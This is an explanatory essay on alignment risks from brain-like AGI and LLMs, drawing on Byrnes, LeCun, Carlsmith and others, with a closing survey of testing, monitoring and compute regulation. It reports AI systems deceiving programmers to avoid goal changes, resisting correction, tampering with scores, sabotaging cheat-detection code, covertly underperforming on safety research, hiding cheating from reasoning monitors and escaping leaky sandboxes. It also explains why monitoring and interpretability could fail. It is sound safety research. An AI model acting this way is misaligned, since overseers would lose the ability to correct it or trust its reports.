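Many different goals also make the same dangerous steps useful. In *The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer open her laptop to change its goals. Letting her do so would make a cure less likely, so the AGI's value function gives that plan a low score and a plan to trick her a high one. The programmer never gave the AGI a desire to deceive people or protect itself. Researchers call this pattern instrumental convergence, because agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation, gaining money and making copies of themselves.

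Some critics reply that honesty is usually in an agent's interest, and that societies change their rules when cheating becomes advantageous. Byrnes answers that an agent that cooperates out of self-interest in 95% of situations will still cheat in the other 5%. The critics have a good point about AIs that people can catch and punish, but their argument is weaker for a superintelligence, which could find or create many situations in which nobody could catch or punish it.

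Byrnes doesn't think people could avoid the problem by staying with LLMs. If LLMs keep getting their abilities from imitation, he expects that they will fall short of superintelligence and that someone will build another design. If developers push LLMs far beyond human knowledge, he thinks they will have to train the models mainly on results, which will make them ruthless too.

One of Byrnes's readers objected that most human inventors pursue results without being ruthless, so a model that imitated them well enough might do the same. Byrnes replied with his example of a sealed data centre, where LLMs would have to make centuries of progress by themselves. Some process would have to choose which new ideas to keep, and he expects that process to gradually replace what the models learned from people. This is plausible for the models' knowledge but less convincing for their values, because a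 model that judged new ideas by values learned from people might choose ideas that preserved those values.

### Exploiting the reward and learning the wrong goal

Specification gaming happens when an agent does what its reward function rewards instead of what the programmers meant. In 2016, OpenAI researchers trained an RL agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. They assumed an agent with a high score would finish the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could circle forever and hit three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire and crashed into other boats, but it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

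Many people think LLMs have made this problem obsolete, because an LLM asked to fix the memory leaks in a program rarely does it by deleting the program. Byrnes replies that a brain-like AGI would get its goals from a reward function written in code, not from a request in English. It could understand what the programmers meant, but it wouldn't necessarily adopt their intention. He borrows a thought experiment from Scott Alexander, in which aliens prove that they created humans and meant them to eat their own children, and people understand the aliens' intention but still refuse.

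Careful programmers can't simply ban loopholes either. They use RL to find solutions they wouldn't have thought of, and the same kind of search that finds a brilliant move in Go also finds loopholes like the one in the lagoon.

Goal misgeneralization happens when the reward function is right but the agent learns a different goal that earned the same rewards during training. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a platform game, and rewarded it for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so going right earned the same rewards as going for the coin. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided obstacles skilfully but often ran past the coin to the end of the level. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels made the failure much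 less common.

Byrnes thinks people who work on LLMs overestimate this second danger for brain-like AGI. An agent that kept learning would get no reward for running past the coin and would soon correct its value function. But the correction would come too late if the agent had already copied itself onto other computers or rewritten its own reward function. The agent might also never correct itself, because it can avoid the experience that would change its mind, as people do when they refuse an addictive drug. These exceptions are narrow, but they include some of the actions people most want to prevent.

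### Motives that shift with learning

A company can test a frozen LLM and then release the same weights. A brain-like AGI would keep changing its weights as it worked, so it could pass every test and later come to want something else, even if nobody changed its reward function.

People change in this way too. Someone who thinks of bees as little machines may read an essay about them, or befriend people who love them, and start to care about how bees feel. The person's innate drives are the same, but they now respond to bees. The change can also go the other way, as when people learn to see a group of humans as less than human.

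Byrnes describes the resulting dilemma in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (July 2026). Suppose programmers give an AGI a stream of labels marking its actions as honest or dishonest. If the AGI keeps learning from the labels while it invents new technology, it will eventually reach situations where the labels no longer match what people mean by honesty, and its motives will follow the labels. If the programmers stop the labels, the AGI will keep a sense of honesty based on ideas it later outgrows.

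He finds both outcomes intuitively unacceptable but leans towards letting the AGI keep learning, since human societies already live with that risk. He also hopes that an AGI with good values would use its foresight to protect those values. The same dilemma would arise with LLMs that learned on the job, so part of the difficulty comes from continual learning and is not specific to the brain's design.

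### Has more RL made LLMs worse?

In June 2025, Byrnes made a partly testable forecast. He thinks a freshly pretrained LLM produces plenty of sincerely kind behaviour, some incoherent or grumpy behaviour, and a little false kindness, which would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose. Training on human feedback removes most of the grumpiness but can't distinguish false kindness from sincere kindness. RL from verifiable rewards then favours whatever succeeds, so he expects it to make models more competent but also increase the share of false kindness.

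Some of the evidence at the time supported him. That month METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had exploited loopholes or tampered with its score in about 30% of runs on a set of AI research tasks, but in less than 1% of runs on a larger set of general tasks. METR thought o3 might have cheated more on the research tasks because it could read the code that scored them.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more worrying effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025). They taught a model about ways to cheat and then trained it by RL on real coding tasks with loopholes. It learned to cheat and also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. In 12% of trials, it tried to sabotage research code meant to detect cheating.

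OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that one of its models covertly did worse work on some safety research, and that the gap grew during RL for reasons the company could not fully explain.

The Anthropic researchers also found a remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks, it still cheated almost every time, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. They think the model had learned to associate cheating with being a bad actor in general, and that the permission removed that association.

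Other results suggest that developers can limit the damage. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its Claude 4 models were 65% less likely than Claude Sonnet 3.7 to take shortcuts on tasks that invited them. That September, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, described training o3 to reason about rules against secret misbehaviour before it acted. The rate of secret misbehaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%, though some of the fall happened because o3 got better at recognising when it was being tested.

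Developers also have an older method, which is to keep the model close to its earlier self. During RL they train it to maximise

$$\text{reward} - \beta \times \text{drift}$$

where the drift measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from what they were before RL, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Byrnes thinks this is a clear benefit when the reward comes from a network trained to predict human approval. Without the penalty, the model finds nonsense that the network happens to like and starts printing something like "bean bean bean". But he doesn't think the method would work for brain-like AGI, in which RL has to build all the skilled behaviour. An agent held close to its starting point would never learn to do anything useful.

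The evidence so far suggests that RL can make an LLM behave worse, but that how much worse depends heavily on the tasks and the training method. It doesn't show behaviour getting steadily worse as developers use more RL. It also can't fully test Byrnes's forecast, because the kind of AI he worries about would seem well behaved until it had an opportunity to betray people.

### LeCun's guardrails

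LeCun thinks engineers can make a planning system safe by building the limits into the planner. In the interview reported by 鉅亨網, he calls LLMs inherently unsafe and says that training on human feedback only makes dangerous output less likely. His alternative is "objective-driven AI". Before it acts, the system would use its world model to predict the result of each possible plan. It would reject every plan that broke a safety rule and choose the one that came closest to the goal from those that remained:

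$$a^* = \arg\min_a C(\hat s_a) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad G_i(\hat s_a) \le 0 \text{ for every rule } i$$

Here $\hat s_a$ is the predicted result of plan $a$, $C$ measures how far that result falls short of the goal, and $G_i$ is positive if the result breaks rule $i$.

TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun warn "maternal instincts" are vital* (2025) quotes a post in which LeCun names submission to humans and empathy as the two essential guardrails, to which he would add many simple ones, such as not running people over. According to Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*, he expects careful engineering and regulation to make AI safe, much as they did with aircraft. His company, AMI Labs, says it is developing systems that plan actions "subject to safety guardrails".

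Checking a predicted result before acting is an advantage. LeCun said at Brown University that almost no current AI agents can predict the outcomes of their actions, and that this might be dangerous. The method should work well in a factory, where engineers can measure the temperature of a tank and set a limit. But no sensor measures submission or empathy. The planner can guarantee only that a number it calculates stays within a limit, and that number may not measure what the engineers intended. LeCun accepts that engineers might design a cost function badly or that the world model might predict wrongly, but he thinks they could find and fix such errors.

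LeCun's 2022 paper suggests hunger, pain and curiosity as built-in costs. Byrnes criticizes this design in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He points out that a robot that dislikes a low battery has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, and that a curious robot has a reason to stop people from giving it dull work.

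The paper has only a few phrases about empathy, such as making the agent feel good when it perceives joy in nearby humans. Byrnes tried to turn them into something a programmer could build. People would watch video from the robot and rate each frame out of 10 for contact with humans, human company, human joy, praise for the robot and human pain. A neural network would learn to predict the ratings, and the cost module would use a weighted average in which pain counts against the total. Suppose all five have equal weight, and a family dinner gets 9, 9, 7, 1 and 0:

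$$\frac{9+9+7+1-0}{5} = 5.2$$

Suppose the robot straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they thank it continually. The ratings could be 10, 10, 10, 10 and 0, for a total of 8, the highest possible score.

Byrnes says he is guessing at what LeCun had in mind. Programmers could add a rule against this scene, but a powerful planner could create many others unlike anything the raters had seen, and would search for those with the best scores. It might find that the network gives good scores to films of happy people, and then add strange textures that raise the score above any real person's. The critic, which estimates the future cost of a plan, could make similar mistakes about unfamiliar plans. A better world model wouldn't solve this, since it would also help the planner find errors in its own costs.

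LeCun's claim is still untested. The planners his collaborators have built try to match a picture of the goal, and their objectives include no term for human welfare. He remained confident in October 2026, when he told Fortune that he had "zero concerns" about a series of incidents with rogue agents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying that the agents did what people had asked and that the sandboxes meant to contain them were leaky. Better sandboxes would have helped, but doing exactly what people ask in a way nobody wanted fits the description of specification gaming, which his own planner would also have to avoid.

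### Would roughly right motives be enough?

Joe Carlsmith, who estimated the brain's computing power, thinks an AI's motives can be strange and still be safe enough. Shortly before joining Anthropic, he made this case in an essay replying to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that training will give AIs a complicated mix of alien drives, and that a powerful AI with such drives will destroy everything people value.

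Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values would lead to disaster if a superintelligence pursued them as hard as it could. But he wants to build an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power, rather than one that people could trust to run the universe. Such an AI could reject any action that involves lying. It would refuse to lie now even if this meant telling five lies later, because it wouldn't be trying to minimise the number of lies in the world.

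He lists four things that affect whether an AI goes rogue: how much it wants the power it would gain, how content it is with its best honest option, how strongly it dislikes the methods it would have to use, and how much it fears failure. An AI with some desire for power might therefore still behave well, especially if people had closed off the easiest ways to go rogue.

Pretraining also gives Carlsmith some hope, because it teaches an LLM what people mean by honesty and helpfulness before developers start to shape its motives. Evolution couldn't aim human desires directly at spreading genes, because early humans had no concept of genes. He complains that pessimists count bad AI behaviour as evidence for their view but don't count the many cases of good behaviour against it. He compares a safe AI to a program that recognises cats, which can be reliable in practice even if it makes mistakes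 that no person would make.

But he concedes that an AI with a long-term goal may look for a way around every prohibition. For example, if it won't lie, it may find a route to power that doesn't involve lying. Alien motives also make its behaviour in new situations harder to predict. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives in AIs smarter than people, and hopes to use earlier AIs to find something better.

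Much of this reassurance depends on pretraining, so it applies less well to brain-like AGI. The idea of judging actions as well as results doesn't depend on pretraining, and Byrnes agrees with it. He thinks a superintelligence could have a mixture of motives, as people do, and believes he is more hopeful about this than Yudkowsky is. He also points out that programmers would write an AGI's innate drives directly, whereas evolution had to find ours by trial and error. But he denies that anyone knows how to write drives that would produce the right mixture.

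In *Risk-Averse AIs*, William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose the more modest aim of training AIs to prefer a small, safe gain to a gamble on ruling the world. Suppose complete control would give an AI a satisfaction of 1, a small payment would give it 0.9, and a failed rebellion would give it 0. A rebellion with an 80% chance of success would be worth 0.8 on average, so the AI would take the payment.

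Byrnes replied to a supporter of this idea in the discussion under *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. He imagined a company asking such an AI how to stop a rival's superintelligence from killing everyone, including the AI. Honest advice works only if people believe it and follow it. Suppose a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and the AI ends up with nothing if either plan fails. With the satisfaction levels above, honest advice is the better choice only if its chance of working is greater than

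$$\frac{0.5 \times 1}{0.9} \approx 56\%$$

Byrnes doubts that people would be so willing to act on unwelcome advice. The AI could also tell them what they wanted to hear and get its reward that day. The supporter answered that every company could adopt the training cheaply, so there wouldn't have to be a dangerous rival. That answers Byrnes's example only if everyone able to build such an AI cooperates.

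### Designing a reward for kindness

In Byrnes's view, the reward function is the most important thing for safety researchers to work on, and he has called for a new field of reward function design. So far, this work has produced a clearer account of why obvious rewards fail and some ideas for better ones. Nobody has written a reward function that gives strong reason to expect a capable brain-like AGI to be kind or obedient.

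Almost every reward function in the RL literature depends only on what an agent does or what happens in the world, such as winning a game. Byrnes calls these rewards "behaviorist". He thinks they will always produce badly misaligned AGI, because they can't distinguish an agent that doesn't misbehave from one that misbehaves without getting caught. He would therefore make the reward depend partly on what the agent is thinking. Curiosity is already rewarded this way in people and in some RL programs, though Byrnes thinks it makes AGI less safe.

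Rewarding thoughts could go wrong in a similar way. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model by RL on coding tasks and penalised it when its written reasoning showed an intention to cheat. The model learned to keep that intention out of its reasoning but still cheated often. This shows that a model can learn to hide the evidence instead of changing its behaviour. A reward based on deeper signals might still work, because written reasoning is only part of what happens inside a model, but Byrnes himself expects many plans of this kind to fail.

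He looks to the brain for a version that works. People can be kind even when no one is watching, and he guesses that the genome produces compassion and respect for norms with the equivalent of a few dozen to a few hundred lines of code. In 2024 he proposed a brain circuit that might produce these motives, and his July 2026 notes describe four rewards that he thinks the circuit generates.

| Drive | What feels rewarding | Use in AGI |
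|---|---|---|
| Sympathy Reward | Thinking that a friend is happy | Keep |
| Approval Reward | Thinking that a friend feels good about you | Keep |
| Schadenfreude Reward | Thinking that an enemy is suffering | Leave out |
| Provocation Reward | Thinking that you have upset an enemy | Leave out |

Sympathy alone would be dangerous, because a superintelligence that only wanted people to feel pleasure might put everyone on a heroin drip. Byrnes hopes that Approval Reward would restrain it. He thinks that in people, the wish for approval grows into pride in being honest or helpful. Some people even care how they would look to Jesus or a cartoon character, and they don't try to brainwash the character into liking them. Such pride could limit what an AGI would be willing to do to get a result.

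The notes describe several ways this could fail. An AGI might not count people among those it cares about, or it might spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. It might be honest only because it can imagine being caught in a lie, and stop being honest once it is too powerful to be caught. Its desire for human happiness might also gradually weaken the norms meant to restrain it. Byrnes now thinks all of these failures are avoidable in principle, but he doesn't know how strong each drive should be.

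Byrnes also worries about which virtues the AGI would take pride in. Someone may become proud of knowing about wine because their friends admire wine experts, or because they loved wine to begin with. Byrnes prefers to start from love of the thing itself, because an AGI that depended mainly on a supervisor's approval would probably learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He would rather give it a strong dislike of confusion and hope that this developed into pride in finding and sharing the truth, as he thinks it did in him.

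The result would be an AGI he calls a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd". It would study the dangers of superintelligence and tell people their options without taking control itself. This is his favourite plan, though he says he hates it and expects it to fail. Even if the AGI were right, people might not believe it.

Such an AGI would need labels for emotions in its world model, so that the reward function could detect when the AGI was thinking about someone's joy or pain. Byrnes leans towards having programmers find and label the emotion concepts after the AGI has watched many videos of people. The AGI would also need a reason to pay attention to people, and conversations in which they could approve or disapprove of it. Nobody yet has a detailed model of human emotions to guide the labelling, and as the AGI learned, its concepts could change until the labels no longer fitted.

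This is still a theory with many open problems. Next, Byrnes plans to study why people's personalities differ. He thinks much of the variation comes from genes that make some innate drives stronger than others. If he could learn which strengths of these drives produce people who care about the truth and respect what others want, programmers would have a better idea of what to write in the reward function.

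## Testing, monitoring and regulating each kind of system

Nobody can yet write a reward function that reliably produces good motives, so people would have to notice bad ones and stop the system in time. Companies and governments have developed several ways to do this for LLMs, but each depends on a feature that a brain-like AGI might lack, such as reasoning in words, keeping the same weights after testing, or needing a huge data centre.

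### Reading a model's reasoning

Before answering a hard question, an LLM usually writes out its working, which a person or another model can check for signs of cheating. The working is readable mainly because the model learned to write by imitating people. RL does little to keep it readable, since it normally rewards only the final answer. The working is still mostly ordinary language, and Byrnes argues that it would by now look like random fragments of words if RL had supplied most of an LLM's ability.

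The transformer's fixed number of layers also helps, because a model that needs more steps has to write down its intermediate results. But text can carry much less information than the model's internal state. One token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 16.6 bits, while the internal list of numbers from which a fairly small model might choose that token takes up 65,536 bits, if the list has 4,096 entries of 16 bits each.

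$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits} \qquad\qquad 4{,}096 \times 16 = 65{,}536 \text{ bits}$$

A network that passed the whole list to its next step could carry up to 4,000 times as much information, in a form nobody could read. Researchers are already working on such designs. One obstacle is that a network that has to wait for its own previous output can't learn from all the tokens of a text in parallel, as a transformer can. The transformer's advantage matters most in pretraining, so it will shrink if companies use more of their computing for RL.

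A model's written reasoning can be readable but incomplete, too. Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) that it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for shortcuts during one training run. The model discussed its shortcuts less openly, but this didn't mean it took fewer of them.

A planner doesn't need words. Over a 200-move game of Go, MuZero simulates 160,000 futures as lists of numbers that needn't match any real board position. A brain-like AGI could probably describe its thoughts, as people can. But it would choose what to say, like any other action, for the expected results, so if it had a reason to deceive people, it would have the same reason to lie about its thoughts.

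### Looking inside the system

Interpretability researchers study a network's internal activity to work out what it represents. LeCun's design might make this easier, because it keeps the world model separate from the costs. Engineers could record each plan the system considered, with its predicted result and cost, before the system acted. They can't get such a record from an LLM, because the same weights hold its knowledge and whatever preferences it has.

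If the world model predicts video, as Dreamer 4's does, a person could watch the future the planner had chosen. A JEPA predicts a list of numbers instead. Engineers could train another network to turn the list into a picture, but it couldn't recover details the JEPA had left out. In Zhang and colleagues' maze test, the higher levels left out the exact pose of the robot's legs. That was harmless there, but a household robot's model might leave out something its owners cared about.

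The Thought Assessors in Byrnes's model would also give engineers a partial view of an AGI's thinking. Each assessor has a fixed meaning, so a log of their outputs could show that the AGI expected praise from a plan, but not whether it meant to earn the praise or trick someone into giving it.

In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, Byrnes warns against relying on interpretability. Some knowledge may have no short description, such as the thousands of habits that make a salesperson charismatic. If each entry in a world model took an hour to understand, one person would need 500 working years to get through a million entries. The AGI would also keep learning, so its developers would have to pause it and check again, while a more careless company could let its own AGI run. He thinks it is a distraction to ask whether a brain-like world model would be easier to read than an LLM,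 because developers would face these problems in either case.

He may be too quick to dismiss the question. LLMs could do much of the reading, and a clear separation between predictions and costs would narrow their search. Competition is the harder problem. A regulator could require every company to pause and check, but only if it knew which companies were running such systems.

### Testing a system that keeps learning

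Tests for dangerous abilities in LLMs are imperfect, partly because models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, but developers at least release the same model they test. A brain-like AGI might fail to understand something during a test and work it out a week later, so Byrnes thinks tests would reveal little about what it could eventually do.

He also doubts that developers would release an early version, so there might be no release to test for. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that engineers could spend their time making the system much better instead of preparing it for customers, and that the project would need so little computing power that it wouldn't depend on early revenue. Superintelligence might then arrive while its developers were still experimenting.

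Tests would have to take place during training, inside a secure environment. If training compressed a 20-year childhood into two weeks, the system would go through about 17 months of development each day. Even with hourly tests, about three weeks of development would pass between one test and the next. Developers could slow the run down or stop it at chosen points, but they would have to plan this beforehand. Byrnes wants researchers to work out the test procedures while brain-like AI still looks unimportant.

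### Help from AI itself

Many people who expect LLMs to reach AGI hope that AI will do much of the safety research. Joe Carlsmith's version of this plan also uses AI to measure risks and to help people hold back development when necessary. OpenAI found that one of its models covertly did worse work on some safety research, which is a reason to worry about the plan, but developers can at least study the problem in models they already have.

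Byrnes thinks asking an untrustworthy AI how to make AI trustworthy is circular. At best, the AI would try to impress its supervisors, and people have often been impressed by wrong ideas about alignment. He also thinks that by the time a brain-like AI could contribute to alignment research, it could very easily invent superintelligence, because that would take only a little more work on a nearly finished design. Alignment would still require new concepts and foresight about problems nobody had encountered.

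Keeping the algorithm secret would make this worse, because few outsiders could help with the research or assess the risk. But if the algorithm became known, Byrnes thinks other groups would build superintelligence before the research could finish. A group with a long lead could go slowly, but he thinks this would gain months at best.

LLMs could still help with safety research on brain-like AGI before any exists, and Byrnes welcomes this. The mathematical results of 2026 suggest that LLMs could help more than he expects on problems whose answers are easy to check. A proposed reward function is hard to check, because nobody can yet run it in a brain-like AGI to see whether it works.

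### Laws that count computing

Regulators can't easily measure how dangerous a model is before someone trains it, but they can estimate how much computing its training will use. EA Crux Project's *Compute Thresholds* describes the resulting laws as a simple rule that developers who exceed a certain number of FLOP take on specific duties. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ FLOP poses systemic risk. California's SB 53, from 2025, uses a threshold of $10^{26}$, as did a 2023 US executive order that President Trump later revoked.

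The table compares these figures with Byrnes's estimate for brain-like AGI.

| Amount of training | FLOP | Multiple of Byrnes's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Byrnes's estimate | $2\times10^{22}$ | 1 |
| EU guideline for counting as a general-purpose model | $10^{23}$ | 5 |
| EU presumption of systemic risk | $10^{25}$ | 500 |
| Byrnes's estimate, if it is 1,000 times too low | $2\times10^{25}$ | 1,000 |
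| California's SB 53 | $10^{26}$ | 5,000 |

If Byrnes is right, a company could train an AGI with a fifth of the computation at which the EU normally starts treating a model as general-purpose. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as posing a systemic risk based on its capabilities, but officials would first have to know about it.

Hardware makes the difference clearer. Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten H100s, a common data-centre chip that can do about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At 40% of full speed, ten of them would finish his training run in

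$$\frac{2\times10^{22}}{10 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 5\times10^{6} \text{ seconds} \approx 58 \text{ days}$$

At a rental price of $2 an hour for each chip, this would cost about $28,000. If his estimate is 1,000 times too low, finishing in the same 58 days would require 10,000 chips and cost $28 million. The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts. Governments could find a site like that, and far fewer groups could afford it than the tens of thousands Byrnes expects.

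A 1,000-fold error would therefore restore much of the case for watching data centres, but less of the case for the legal thresholds. The training run would use twice the compute of the EU threshold but only a fifth of California's. It wouldn't stay above the EU threshold for long. EA Crux Project estimates that algorithmic efficiency roughly doubles each year, and one doubling would bring the run down to the EU's $10^{25}$.

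Supporters of thresholds know that algorithms improve. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends thresholds only as an initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely, and suggests the link between compute and risk may weaken gradually. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* also calls for a way to update the threshold. Updating makes sense for LLMs, because regulators can track their efficiency from one model to the next. It wouldn't help with a new design that suddenly cut the compute needed by a factor of 1,000. Lowering the threshold in advance to $10^{22}$ FLOP would cover Byrnes's case, but it would also cover a huge number of harmless models.

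A threshold might even encourage the search for a new design. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that companies already want to use less computing to save money, and that a threshold gives them another reason. That reason is probably weak for companies that spend billions on data centres, but it might matter more to a start-up deciding whether to stay just below the threshold.

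Limiting computing also does surprisingly little to stop people improving algorithms. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 pretraining improvements used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found that about half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more computing than was used for GPT-2. These were all improvements to LLMs, but such limits should be even less of an obstacle to someone looking for an algorithm that needs as little computing as Byrnes expects.

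Some proposals would regulate companies instead of models. A Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) suggests rules for any company whose annual spending on research or computing passes a set threshold, including rules on how it handles secret algorithms. If Google DeepMind found the new design, these rules would apply however little computing the design needed. But if the final stage of development took 30 person-years at $500,000 each, a small company could pay the $15 million cost and remain far below the threshold. SB 53 has a similar gap, since its strictest requirements apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

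*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* explains that so many plans still start with computing because frontier AI needs a great deal of it and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, which gives governments something to control. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says that knowing where the giant data centres are and what they run would be only marginally helpful. He thinks the research to worry about is people trying small models and publishing the results, and he considers regulation of that too unlikely to be worth discussing. He notes that the US once restricted exports of an algorithm, but the rules failed to stop its spread before a court struck them down.

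### The proposals to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways to pace AI development. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* interprets pacing as controlling when AIs above a given level of ability appear. Dario Amodei took up the idea in September.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous AI. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology with experiments on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from today's models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

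This argument assumes the dangerous systems will resemble today's models. If Byrnes is right, experiments on LLMs may have much the same weakness Amodei saw in 2023. Extra time would still be valuable, but only to researchers studying the right kind of system.

In November 2026, Amodei set out principles for a law in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies. They would assess the risks of a new frontier model whenever they began to train it or use it internally, and government agencies or licensed testers could block any model that was too dangerous. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's.

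If LLMs scale to AGI, these measures suit the situation fairly well, because a few companies would be training large models over many months. Zvi Mowshowitz supports much of the plan but doubts it would be strong enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he says a company could write a risk report that satisfied the law without revealing much. He also says companies haven't given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

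That restriction would matter even more with a brain-like design. Evaluators who could see every research project might notice a small team making unusual progress, which no computing threshold would detect. But a new learning algorithm would be the company's most valuable secret, so the company would want to hide it from evaluators more than anything else.

Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help build the next one. In the takeoff forecast behind *AI 2027*, getting from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes three steps and 13 months. If each step depended on one new model, a 90-day wait before each would extend this to about 22 months. The real delay would be smaller, since researchers could keep working with older models. The wait would usefully slow AI that improves itself, but it would have little effect on the takeoff Byrnes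 expects, in which an ordinary human team needs no help from its own AI.

To control the overall pace of AI development, Amodei prefers limits on capability to caps on computing. An agency would set capability levels that no company could exceed without matching improvements in safety. This approach would suit a brain-like AGI better than a FLOP threshold, because a system that needed little computing would have to meet the same standard. It would still require a test that works on a system that keeps learning, and the law would have to cover small companies.

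Choosing a test could also mean assuming a particular design. Diario TI reports that Amodei welcomed OpenAI's proposal to use perplexity as a step towards a common measure of ability. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so it suits LLMs. A brain-like AGI could be an excellent engineer and still, like people, be poor at predicting the next word.

Anthropic has started to slow down on its own. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January and will try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve its successor. Small-scale research continues in the meantime.

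Byrnes's objection to pauses concerns that kind of research. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he wrote that a pause on record-sized training runs would probably be good if AGI came from LLMs, but probably counterproductive if it came from something very different. He guessed that companies divide their effort between scaling and work on algorithms, so limiting scaling would speed up the work on algorithms. Nobody has shown that this happens, and Anthropic's delay gives only weak support for it. The company has also moved dozens of staff into safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others, and those people won't be looking for new algorithms.

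Byrnes would rather ask researchers to stop publishing ideas that could lead to AGI, and ask managers to stop rewarding publication. He points out that SpaceX publishes far less than AI companies. He expects less publishing to delay AGI only slightly, and it would make dangerous progress harder for outsiders to see.

Some politicians want to go further than Amodei. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a plan by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to permanently ban superintelligence, which they define partly as AI that can match or exceed human cognitive performance. Casar renewed the call after Amodei's November essay, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. The ban would cover any design, but it would be much harder to enforce if someone could build such an AI with a few rented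 chips. WLRN also describes the Frontier Act, which would base audits on a company's revenue and resources and so could miss a small laboratory.

All of these proposals faced obstacles. Trump called the claim that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Amodei's plan also depends on chip export controls to keep China behind. Those controls are very weak if AGI needs only ten advanced chips, though they are strong if it needs tens of thousands.

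### Who gains from criticism of LLMs?

Byrnes worries that campaigns against LLMs help the people he considers most dangerous. A researcher trying to replace LLMs can tell campaigners that they are on the same side because both dislike LLMs. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes says nearly everyone he can think of who does this research describes it in safety-sounding terms, such as "controllability", "robustness" or "interpretability". He thinks most of them are sincere but mistaken, and that they will persuade regulators too.

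LeCun's promise of systems that are "controllable and safe by design" fits this description, but it may still be true. A regulator could ask for evidence that the system's cost functions measure what the designers intend, and that its planner can't find bad plans that score well.

Campaigners have a good reason to talk about LLMs. Byrnes imagines them replying that people warned about AGI in general for decades, and that hardly anyone listened until they could see actual systems. He has no real answer to this. Campaigners could still add that the danger doesn't depend on LLMs, which would make it harder for someone to present a replacement for LLMs as the solution.

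LeCun thinks that fear of extinction is misplaced, whichever design succeeds, and that it does harm. NDTV reports that on November 22 he accused Amodei of exaggerating the dangers so that governments would outlaw open models, whose weights anyone can download, and leave him in control. LeCun called this "a new form of medieval obscurantism" and compared it to Ottoman limits on printing. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

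LeCun is right to worry about rules that protect large companies from competition, and even a well-meant law could do that. But Amodei's motives don't affect whether AI is dangerous. Byrnes has no large AI company to protect, and he is more worried about extinction than most people who work on LLM safety.

Whether AGI is brain-like also affects the dispute over open models. Keeping an LLM's weights secret can stop other people from using a dangerous model, because few could afford to train their own. If a brain-like AGI costs $28,000 to train, developers would need to keep the learning algorithm secret instead, because anyone who learned it from a paper could train a new system.

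### Dividing the effort

The table shows how far today's measures would carry over to more capable LLMs and to the brain-like AGI Byrnes expects.

| Measure | More capable LLMs | Brain-like AGI | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading written reasoning | Partly | Not | Its plans needn't pass through words |
| Interpretability | Carries over | Partly | Its world model keeps changing |
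| Ability tests before release | Carries over | Not | It learns after the test, and may never reach a release |
| AI help with safety research | Partly | Partly | LLMs could help early; its own help may come too late |
| Computing thresholds | Carries over, with updates | Not | Its training would be 500 times below the EU figure |
| Oversight of large data centres | Carries over | Not, or partly if early versions are inefficient | Ten chips could be enough |
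| Evaluators inside companies | Carries over | Partly | A small group might build it elsewhere |
| Waiting period for self-improvement | Carries over | Not | Humans could finish the work |

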